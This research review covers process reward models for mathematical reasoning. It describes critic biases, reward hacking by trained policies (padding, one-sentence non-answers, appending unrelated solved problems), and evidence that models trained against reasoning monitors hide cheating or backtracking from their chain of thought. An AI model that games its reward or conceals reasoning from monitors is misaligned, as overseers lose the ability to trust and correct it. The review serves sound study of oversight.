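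Recent general models do better as judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) phrased wrong answers assertively and correct ones with doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Invented citations misled the models far more than tone did. When the wrong answer cited a fabricated study or institution, their accuracy was 78.8%, 51.0% and 71.2%, respectively. These were factual questions, where a judge may already know the answer, so the results may not carry over to a long derivation.

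The judge's instructions also matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate more assertive shifted the probability of the verdict by 0.04 to 0.11 with an ordinary prompt, by at most 0.02 with the most resistant prompting method, and by up to 0.14 with the most susceptible one. The subject being judged probably makes a difference too. Judges of job interviews in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) scored confident answers 3.28 on average and hedged ones 2.61, but an employer might consider confidence relevant.

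A reasoning step can be wrong because it claims too much certainty. If the first three cases give 1, 4 and 9, "this suggests that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*²" is a sound step, but "this proves it" is false. A good critic should score the assertive version lower. A critic with the bias that Fein and colleagues found would tend to score it higher, and would mark down the tentative steps that make up honest exploration. Whether step-level critics share this bias is an open question.

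### Early answers

There is less evidence that critics favour early answers. In the closest test, again on whole-answer reward models, Fein and colleagues used grade-school problems with a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a wordier correct one of about 477. An older model favoured the long version. Several newer ones picked the correct solution less often when it was long, probably because their developers had trained them not to reward length. These models can prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one, but the long version was deliberately padded, and nobody moved the answer earlier in an otherwise unchanged solution.

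At least one step-level critic has the opposite weakness. Shihab and colleagues inserted redundant restatements and checks into solutions, and 47.6% of the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM rose by more than a tenth. They also work out when padding pays under the mean rule. If a solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r*, and *m* added steps have an average score of *r*′, the mean changes by

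*m*(*r*′ − *r*) / (*k* + *m*).

Padding raises a solution's average score whenever the added steps score higher than that average. Three restatements that each score 0.95 would raise the short wrong solution from 0.875 to 0.92, just above the direct solution's 0.917.

The aggregation rule can favor early answers even when the critic doesn't. Suppose a critic has a 10% chance of wrongly giving any sound step a low score. A solution with two sound steps then has an 81% chance of getting no low scores, while one with ten has only a 35% chance. Under the minimum rule, which scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, the shorter solution will usually win.

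### High scores without support

Unsupported scores are the best documented of the three. Agrawal and colleagues found that two of the critics they tested approved more than two-thirds of the wrong steps. *PRMBench* (2025) found the same pattern in two critics that judged more than 95% of good steps correctly but only 17% of bad ones.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives an example from a critic trained on Monte Carlo labels, which often mark false steps as correct. The critic gave a high score to a step asserting that 481 is prime, though 481 is 13 × 37. It also gave a low score to a correct conversion between number bases, so it didn't simply score every step high.

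The lower half of the table from *Reward Under Attack* also bears on this claim. Skywork's critic lowered its score by only 0.15 on average when a solution made an assumption that nothing before it supported, such as "assuming that *a* and *b* are both greater than 20". Qwen's critic lowered its score much more, but it missed a substantial share of the cases. Removing the question lowered a solution's score from Qwen's critic by only 0.07. A critic whose scores barely depend on the question can check whether the arithmetic is consistent, but not whether the solution answers what was asked. The result for swapped questions is less certain, because the paper's main text describes Skywork's critic as the stricter of the two, while the paper's averages show the reverse.

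Whether an early high score is an error depends on what the score measures. Suppose the policy solves a kind of problem 3% of the time, and its opening line only restates the problem. That line should score near 1 if the score measures whether the reasoning so far is free of mistakes, but about 0.03 if it measures the chance that the policy will solve the problem.

*PRMBench* breaks down error detection by the position of the wrong step, and *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* found that Qwen's critic tended to flag mistakes late, so it kept giving high scores for a step or more after the argument had failed. Both measure whether a critic notices a mistake, but neither shows when in a solution critics are most overconfident. To measure that, a researcher would have to sample continuations from prefixes of every length and compare their success rates with the scores, which none of these experiments did.

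There is better evidence about which problems make critics overconfident. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes a critic built at the company FuturixAI that predicts whether a finished solution is correct, calibrated on about a thousand labelled answers. The critic was overconfident on problems that the policy mostly failed, where its average prediction was 0.28 and the true success rate was 0.17.

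Scores can also recover when they shouldn't. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows an example in which a rival critic gives high scores again after a fatal error, while the paper's own critic lowers its score at the error and keeps it low. The score should stay low unless the policy fixes the mistake, as in the repaired solutions that Yang and colleagues tested.

### Training a policy on nothing but the critic

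A bias in a critic that hardly shows on ordinary text can still do damage when a policy is trained on the critic's scores. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems, with a critic's score as the only reward and no separate check of the answers.

One training run used the last step's score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter critic as the reward. As the policy learned to write elaborate but incorrect mathematics, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

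They then tested how much of this came from style. They gave the trained policy new problems from AIME 2025, had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, and scored both versions.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The remaining 57% may reflect better reasoning, but it could just as well come from impressive-looking content that raises the critic's score, such as more equations or more ambitious methods.

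Rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by about 0.02 and those of the trained policy's solutions by 0.169. This is probably because the trained policy constantly uses phrasing that the critic overrates, while few ordinary solutions use it. Part of the gap may also come from using different critics, since the test on ordinary text used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter critic and the training run used the smaller one.

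The other run used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter critic and the minimum rule. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every question with a single sentence promising to work through the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so a critic that looks for errors had nothing to penalize. This is a serious failure but hardly premature confidence, because the policy asserted no conclusion.

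Tiwari and colleagues also ran a computer search for text strings that raise a flawed solution's score when added to it. The search succeeded against the smallest critic, had little effect on Skywork's larger one and failed against Qwen's. These search results show a worst case. The training runs are more realistic because the policy wrote natural text and nobody set out to attack the critic.

The training result comes from a narrow setup. The policy was small and could solve almost no AIME problems before training, so even a good reward would have had little accuracy to build on. The training set was a single year's competition, and the critics were open models from an earlier generation. Most developers would also reward correct answers, or at least require an answer, and either would have ruled out the one-sentence solution.

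### What other developers found

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, tried process reward models and dropped them. Its January 2025 report gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned critic invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered such critics useful for picking among solutions and guiding a search. It published no measurements of the hacking, so its account rests on an experienced developer's judgement.

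*ScalePRM* describes hacking in more detail. Its critic writes a check of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. Without rules on format, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The critic judged the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the real task fell to nearly zero.

The other ways the policy exploited the reward depended on the formula. Rewarding the share of correct steps led to the padding described earlier. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so each of ten correct steps received 0.1 and a single correct step received 1. The policy then put its whole solution into one step. With the same critic, the policy wrote far too many steps under one formula and only one under the other, which suggests that the reward formula affects length more than any bias in the critic toward early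 answers does.

With the format rules in place and the critic's final verdict as the only reward, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.4% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers. The critic was twice the policy's size and had learned from a 32-billion-parameter model, so the policy may have benefited from the larger models' knowledge. Still, the result contradicts any general claim that a critic can't serve as the only reward. *ScalePRM* also raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0% by using the verdicts on single steps sparingly, to cancel credit for wrong steps in accepted solutions and blame for correct steps in rejected ones.

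Agnihotri and Kapoor had similar success. Their 1.7-billion-parameter policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a 500-problem subset of MATH with their critic as the only reward, and to 76.9% with the answer key. A random reward added less than a point. They saw no sign of reward hacking, but trained for only 100 steps. Like *ScalePRM*, they used a critic much larger than the policy and used it to score the whole solution.

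### Attempts to fix the problem

One response is to train the critic against a generator that rewrites correct steps as wrong ones, as in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025). The generator gets +1 if the critic accepts its wrong step, 0 if the critic rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The critic gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. As the critic improves, the generator has to produce subtler mistakes. Half of the critic's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the critic can still detect older kinds of mistakes.

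Guiding a solver with this critic raised accuracy by 3.4 points on average over the strongest rival critic, and by 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. With the largest solver, the average gain was 1.3 points. An automatic comparison with a reference solution determines whether a rewritten step counts as wrong, so the critic might also learn to reject valid steps that the reference doesn't contain.

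Juneja and colleagues tested this critic as a guide, not as a training reward. A generator that corrupts single steps reproduces only some of what a policy can do. It would prepare a critic for a confident miscount like the 49 pairs, but not for a solution that avoids mistakes by containing no mathematics. Two methods described earlier could also help against unsupported scores. Agrawal and colleagues train the critic to reject a conclusion that comes before the step it relies on, and Li and colleagues have the critic estimate how reliable its own score is.

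Another response is to keep the critic unchanged and change how training assigns credit. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. *Minimum-based credit assignment*, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in *Stop Summation* (2025), uses the lowest of those rewards instead. The table compares the two methods for a solution whose third step is wrong.

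| Step | Critic's score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the policy adds a trivial opening step that scores 0.95, that step receives a reward of 3.85 under the sum but only 0.2 under the minimum, so using the minimum removes the benefit of padding. Cheng and colleagues report that training with the sum collapsed almost at once, while training with the minimum performed about as well as training on checked answers. Training with the minimum improved further when they also checked the answers to about a tenth of the problems.

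Taking the minimum penalizes the two sound steps for the mistake that follows them, and it doesn't correct the score of a short solution that the critic overrates throughout. Under this rule, the two-step solution with 49 pairs gets 0.85, higher than both correct solutions. The run that collapsed to one sentence also used the minimum, but as a single score for the whole solution rather than as separate credit for each step.

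Combining the critic with checked answers deals with the short wrong solution directly. In one of the rewards that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested, a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns half of its *progress*, the share of steps that the critic expects to come before the first error:

progress = *q*(none) + Σ *q*(*k*) · (*k* − 1)/*n*,

where *q*(none) is the critic's probability that the solution contains no error, *q*(*k*) its probability that the first error is in step *k*, and *n* the number of steps. Suppose the critic gives the short wrong solution an 85% chance of having no error, a 10% chance of an error in Step 1 and a 5% chance of one in Step 2. Its progress is 0.85 + 0 + 0.05 × ½ = 0.875, so it earns 0.44. Both correct solutions earn 1, however badly the critic scores them.

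The partial credit is meant to help on hard problems. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the policy learns nothing if they all fail and earn 0. After training with this combined reward on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, the policy scored 75.7% on the MATH subset, compared with 75.3% for checked answers alone and 74.1% for the critic alone. Agnihotri and Kapoor got results almost a point apart when they tested one model twice, so the 0.4-point gain over checked answers is not evidence that the partial credit helped.

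The formula can also favor non-answers over serious attempts on the hardest problems. If no attempt reaches the right answer, a serious attempt with its first error halfway through scores about 0.25. A one-sentence response that only promises to solve the problem contains no error, so it could score almost 0.5 unless the developer also requires an answer.

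## Whether critics lead models to hide their backtracking

Training that penalises visible backtracking can change a policy in three ways. The policy may make *fewer false starts* because it has learned to pick a sound approach at once. It may *give up sooner*, accepting its first answer and losing accuracy on problems that need a second attempt. Or it may *conceal* its backtracking, still trying and rejecting approaches but leaving the rejected ones out of what it writes. The objection to critics is about this last change. "Conceal" doesn't imply an intention to deceive here, since mathematicians also publish proofs without their failed attempts.

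When summing the odd numbers, the policy counted 49 pairs, noticed that the result didn't match 50², and recounted. If training against such corrections reduced false starts, the policy would count 25 pairs the first time. If it made the policy give up sooner, the policy would answer 4,900. If it led the policy to hide its backtracking, the policy would still count 49 and reject that number, but it would write down only the 25.

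### Telling the results apart

The text gets cleaner in all three cases, so counting words such as "wait" can't separate them. A drop in accuracy points to giving up. But concealment and fewer false starts can produce the same text and the same accuracy, so a researcher needs evidence of attempts from outside the text that the critic scores to tell them apart.

| Result | Visible corrections | Accuracy | Attempts outside the text |
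|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false starts | Fall | Holds or rises | Fall |
| Giving up sooner | Fall | Falls where a second try is needed | Fall |
| Concealment | Fall | Roughly holds | Continue |

One way to get this evidence is to give the policy a calculator that logs every call, while the critic reads only the prose. If the log shows that the policy computed 49 × 100 and dropped the result, but the prose never mentions it, the policy has hidden an attempt. Attempts made entirely inside the network are harder to find. A researcher would have to detect the rejected answer in the network's internal activity, then disrupt that activity to see whether the final answer changes, because the activity might play no part in the reasoning.

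### What the reward favours

Which kind of solution training favors depends on whether the developer also checks answers. Suppose the reward uses the critic's lowest step score, which is 0.40 for the solution with the corrected miscount, 0.80 for the direct solution and 0.85 for the short wrong solution that the critic overrates. The last column halves this score and adds 1 if the answer is right.

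| What the policy writes | Critic only | Answer check plus critic |
|---|---|---|
| Miscount, correction, right answer | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Direct solution, right answer | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Miscount, wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.425 |

With the critic alone, the policy gets the most reward by accepting 4,900. The answer check removes that incentive, but the clean solution still gets 0.20 more reward than the corrected one. Its reward is the same whether the policy never considered 49 pairs or considered and rejected them without writing that down, so even with the answer check, the policy can increase its reward by hiding its backtracking.

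### Four conditions for concealment

A model is likely to hide its backtracking only if the critic gives backtracking lower scores and training uses those scores to update the model. The model must also be able to backtrack without writing it out, and learning to do that must be easier than learning to reason without needing to backtrack.

There is fair evidence that critics mark down repaired mistakes, mainly from the three critics that Yang and colleagues tested. One reason to expect this is that PRM800K's labels mostly stop at the first mistake, so few of them cover the steps that follow one. An early phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, didn't fill this gap, because Lightman and colleagues had labellers rate several alternatives for each step and then continued the solution from a good one, leaving the rejected alternatives out of the text. There is little evidence about how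 critics score exploration that contains no mistake.

The label filter in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* discounts only explicit corrections, so a continuation that works around a mistake without mentioning it still counts as a success for the mistaken step. If a developer kept updating the labels with continuations from the policy being trained, a correction would lower the earlier step's label only if it was explicit.

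The policy comes under pressure to hide its backtracking when a developer uses the critic's scores as a reward, or trains the policy on solutions the critic picked. A reward like the one in *Save the Good Prefix* avoids this pressure because it doesn't penalize a visible repair in a correct solution. Using the critic only to choose among finished solutions also avoids it, because the policy doesn't change. Users may see fewer corrections if the critic scores clean solutions higher, but the policy backtracks as often as before.

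Whether the policy can do the rejected work without writing it down depends on how long that work is. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, can take only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing something down. A longer chain of steps must go through the written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, which serves as working memory. A policy could plausibly notice a miscount of pairs without writing it down, but two pages of failed algebra would be much harder to hide this way.

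Because of this limit, some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but not necessarily all of it or in a form a reader can understand. Korbak and colleagues also expect fewer tasks to need written reasoning as models become able to do more internally. For now, short detours are the easiest to hide, and long failed attempts, from which a reader would learn more, are the hardest.

Least is known about whether a policy learns to hide backtracking more easily than to avoid needing it. Some of its solutions may show no backtracking because it found the right approach immediately, and others because it discarded a bad idea before writing anything. Both kinds of solution get the same reward, so training would strengthen both habits. Which habit grows faster would depend on how common each is at the start and how often each leads to a right answer.

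### Evidence from penalties on misconduct

The closest experiments penalise content other than backtracking in a model's reasoning. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can remove the visible signs of misconduct while the misconduct continues. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues found in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (June 2025) that penalised content can disappear from the text while the model still does the task by the same method. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) that models learn to hide real reasoning much less readily than they learn to hide messages, except on one task that made hiding convenient.

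Penalising backtracking resembles penalising misconduct in that the developer penalises the text but still rewards the final result. The policy therefore does best if it can keep a useful behaviour and drop the words that reveal it.

Backtracking also differs from misconduct such as cheating on a test. Cheating earns the reward directly, and the honest alternative is to solve a problem that may be too hard for the policy. A rejected approach earns nothing by itself and is useful only if it helps the policy find a better one. If the policy can learn to start with the better approach, it loses nothing by skipping the rejected one. Cheating may also need only a line or two of reasoning, whereas a failed derivation can be long. The results on misconduct therefore show that a penalty on text can lead a policy to stop writing about a behaviour while continuing it, but they probably overstate how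 strongly a penalty on backtracking would have this effect.

*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* classifies a reward on reasoning as aligned with the task reward, orthogonal to it, or in conflict with it. In one test, a length penalty conflicted with a task that required the model to track a changing state, and the model's reasoning became ambiguous to a reader. By the same logic, a penalty on backtracking would conflict with the task on hard problems, where the policy needs to write out its failed attempts to learn from them. On easy problems, the penalty might only remove unnecessary checks.

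### Measurements of reflection during training

*Linking Process to Outcome* tracks reflective language while a policy trains on step scores. Its method, *Conditional Reward Modeling* (CRM), trains a critic to estimate *h*_t, the probability that step *t* puts the solution beyond recovery, given that no earlier step did. The reward for the step is

*r*_t = log(1 − *h*_t).

If *h* is 0.05 for a sound step and 0.60 for the count of 49 pairs, the rewards are −0.05 and −0.92. No step can earn more than zero, so recounting the pairs can't recover the lost 0.92. The training labels are lenient because they treat any solution that ends correctly as having been recoverable throughout. But the formula assumes that the chance of success can only fall, and recounting the pairs raises it. In principle, then, CRM gives a policy an incentive to leave out a mistake that the critic rates as possibly fatal.

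In practice, reflective language became more common under CRM. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with no check on its answers, the number of phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" per 1,000 tokens rose steadily, as did accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Under an ordinary process reward model and under PQM, a critic that learns to rank neighbouring steps, the number hardly grew and accuracy collapsed early.

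The paper concludes that CRM encourages self-reflection. Reflective language did become more common under CRM, which shows that training on step scores doesn't necessarily suppress it. The contrast with the other two critics is weaker evidence, because those runs ended in reward hacking, with long, almost entirely repetitive text that would have lowered any count of reflective phrases. Reflection also became more frequent during training in *SRPO* (2025), which didn't use CRM, so CRM's way of assigning credit may not have caused the rise.

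The count is also an imperfect measure of backtracking, because a policy can write "let's check" and find nothing wrong, or abandon an approach without using any phrase on the list. No count of written phrases can detect attempts the policy didn't write down.

Studies of length penalties offer some evidence on whether models backtrack less because they make fewer false starts or because they give up. *REA-RL* (2025) found that a reward for short solutions sharply reduced reflective words on easy problems but not on hard ones, where the policy needed reflection to earn the accuracy reward. This is consistent with the policy dropping checks it didn't need. The paper also describes a case where very short reasoning led to a planning error, which is closer to giving up.

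Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used a length penalty to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter reasoning. A language model judge then rated each text from 0 to 4 for *coverage* (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility. After 200 training steps, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of hard science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems.

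These declines suggest that some of the reasoning behind the answers became harder to follow or disappeared from the text. But the coverage rating measures only whether the text includes the reasoning needed for the output. Rejected approaches usually aren't needed, so a text that hides every false start could still score 4.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly tests whether critics lead models to hide their backtracking. Such an experiment would have to train a model with a critic that gives corrections lower scores, then look for attempts that the model still makes and rejects but no longer writes out.

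### The case for and against rewarding reasoning text

Lightman and colleagues argue that supervising steps is safer than supervising outcomes because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a reward for outcomes is an imperfect proxy that a model may learn to exploit. They also expect the reasoning to be easier to interpret, because the model learns to follow a process that people approve of. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes this as "an important alignment benefit". Step supervision also improved accuracy at choosing solutions, so it had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Both texts say it was unknown whether the results would hold outside mathematics.

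Korbak and colleagues argue for leaving reasoning text unrewarded. If training rewards only the final result, they say, the reasoning is shaped only by how well it helps reach that result, so it may contain things that would never appear in the policy's answer, such as an intention to cheat. An automated monitor can then read the reasoning and flag problems. Training the reasoning to be shorter, to use valid steps or to follow a certain style could make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision.

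Supporters of step supervision want a clean and valid argument, but false starts are useful to a monitor because they can show which approaches the model considered and why it dropped them. A policy that hides its backtracking could produce steps that people endorse while depriving the monitor of that information.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Bowen Baker is an author of both, and John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who also worked on the 2023 paper, endorsed the 2025 one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that supervising steps might make models reason more safely and could help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of *monitorability* (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning) in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They recommend measuring this loss rather than banning step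 supervision.

They are also cautious about showing reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but their reactions might push developers to train the reasoning to look safe. If customers dislike watching a model change its mind, developers could face the same pressure to hide its backtracking.

### What developers have done

OpenAI's position had changed by 2025. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, the company proposed training only against monitors that see the output but not the reasoning. OpenAI's system card for a 2026 model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, describes backtracking as desirable, since training teaches the company's models to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". DeepSeek took a different approach with an earlier model, rewarding the coherence of its reasoning text, according to Skaf and colleagues.

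OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed reasoning to rewards. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that some graders (language models whose scores contribute to the reward) could read the chain of thought during the training of several recent models. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

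OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It reran the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on that measure. It concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed and said that the evidence removed about 80% of its additional concern. Its main reservation was that weak pressure can matter in a very large training run. If the run used ten trillion tokens, and access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have been affected. OpenAI also tested how much training it takes to change certain properties of reasoning, such as how confident it sounds, but rarer content might respond at a different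 rate. Redwood did not mention any measurement of backtracking in its review.

Anthropic's exposure was larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the company's second independent incident. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were also affected. According to AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic was unsure how large the effect was and said it may have influenced opaque reasoning and the ability to keep secrets. There is no public information on whether the rewards in any of these runs favoured reasoning without corrections.

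Models may learn to hide their backtracking even if graders never see the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may learn to make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces that kind of reasoning. Something similar could happen with backtracking, because a good final answer normally leaves out failed attempts and the policy may carry that style into its reasoning. Redwood Research notes that companies sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on an existing tendency to leave things out.

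### Rewarding disclosure

Another option is to reward a model for admitting problems. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. They had noticed that a model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same response tended to call it correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws.

The critic, which Shao and colleagues call a verifier, lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. They first trained it only to match human experts' scores, so it could give a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. They therefore trained a second critic to check whether the cited problems were real and justified the score. By that second critic's own ratings, the average quality of the verifier's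 analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

The policy writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. If *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ the policy's own score, and *m* the quality of its assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

0.76*s* + 0.24 · (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) · *m*.

The table gives the highest possible reward in each case, with *m* = 1.

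| Verifier's score | Policy claims 1 | Policy claims 0.5 | Policy claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For any proof, the policy earns the most reward when its own rating agrees with the verifier's. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the policy rates it worthless and nothing if the policy rates it perfect. Finding and fixing a flaw earns much more reward than reporting it, so the policy is also encouraged to check its work before submitting it.

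With a large amount of computation, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs. For the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. When the model used its own scores to pick the best of 32 proofs, the verifier scored that proof well above the average. These results suggest that the model's assessments of its own proofs are informative, but the experiments don't include a version trained without the reward for honest assessment, so they don't show how much that reward contributed.

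This design rewards the policy for disclosing flaws in the proof it submits, which removes a reason to hide known mistakes. It neither rewards nor penalizes hiding approaches the policy tried and dropped. A policy that rejects three approaches, doesn't mention them and submits a correct proof with an accurate assessment still earns the full 1.00.

*R2-Write* (2026) comes closer to rewarding visible revision, although it deals with open-ended writing, not mathematics. Its evaluation checks whether each reflection identifies a real problem, whether the suggested revision fits the grading criteria, and whether the final text includes that revision. Adding a reward for the thinking process improved results on this evaluation and made the thinking 20% shorter than with standard reinforcement learning. A reward like this could encourage models to write down useful corrections while still discouraging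 needless doubt.

Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning for being informative about the output. For a prompt *x*, they sample several pairs of a reasoning text *z* and an output *o*, and give each pair the reward

[log π(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log(average of π(*o* | *x*, *z*′) over all the sampled texts *z*′)] / (length of *o*).

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other texts. The average over all four is 0.35, so the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8 minus that of 0.35, or 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four texts, the reward would be zero. The training concentrates on the least informative texts. It also penalises changes in which output follows from a given text, which discourages the model from giving words private meanings.

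On the science questions, this training recovered 56% of the score lost to the length penalty and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the lost score. It also helped a monitor catch a policy that had learned to cheat on programming tests without showing it in its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the training and 37.4% afterwards, with false alarms in 3.9% of the other cases.

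Anwar and colleagues point out that such an improvement can happen in two ways. The model may write down a strategy it previously left out, or switch to a different strategy whose reasoning is easier to read. Their reward doesn't distinguish between the two. It also does little to bring back concealed backtracking, because it measures how well the reasoning predicts the output. An account of the 49 pairs would hardly help predict the answer 2,500, so a policy could get as much reward by writing only about the 25.
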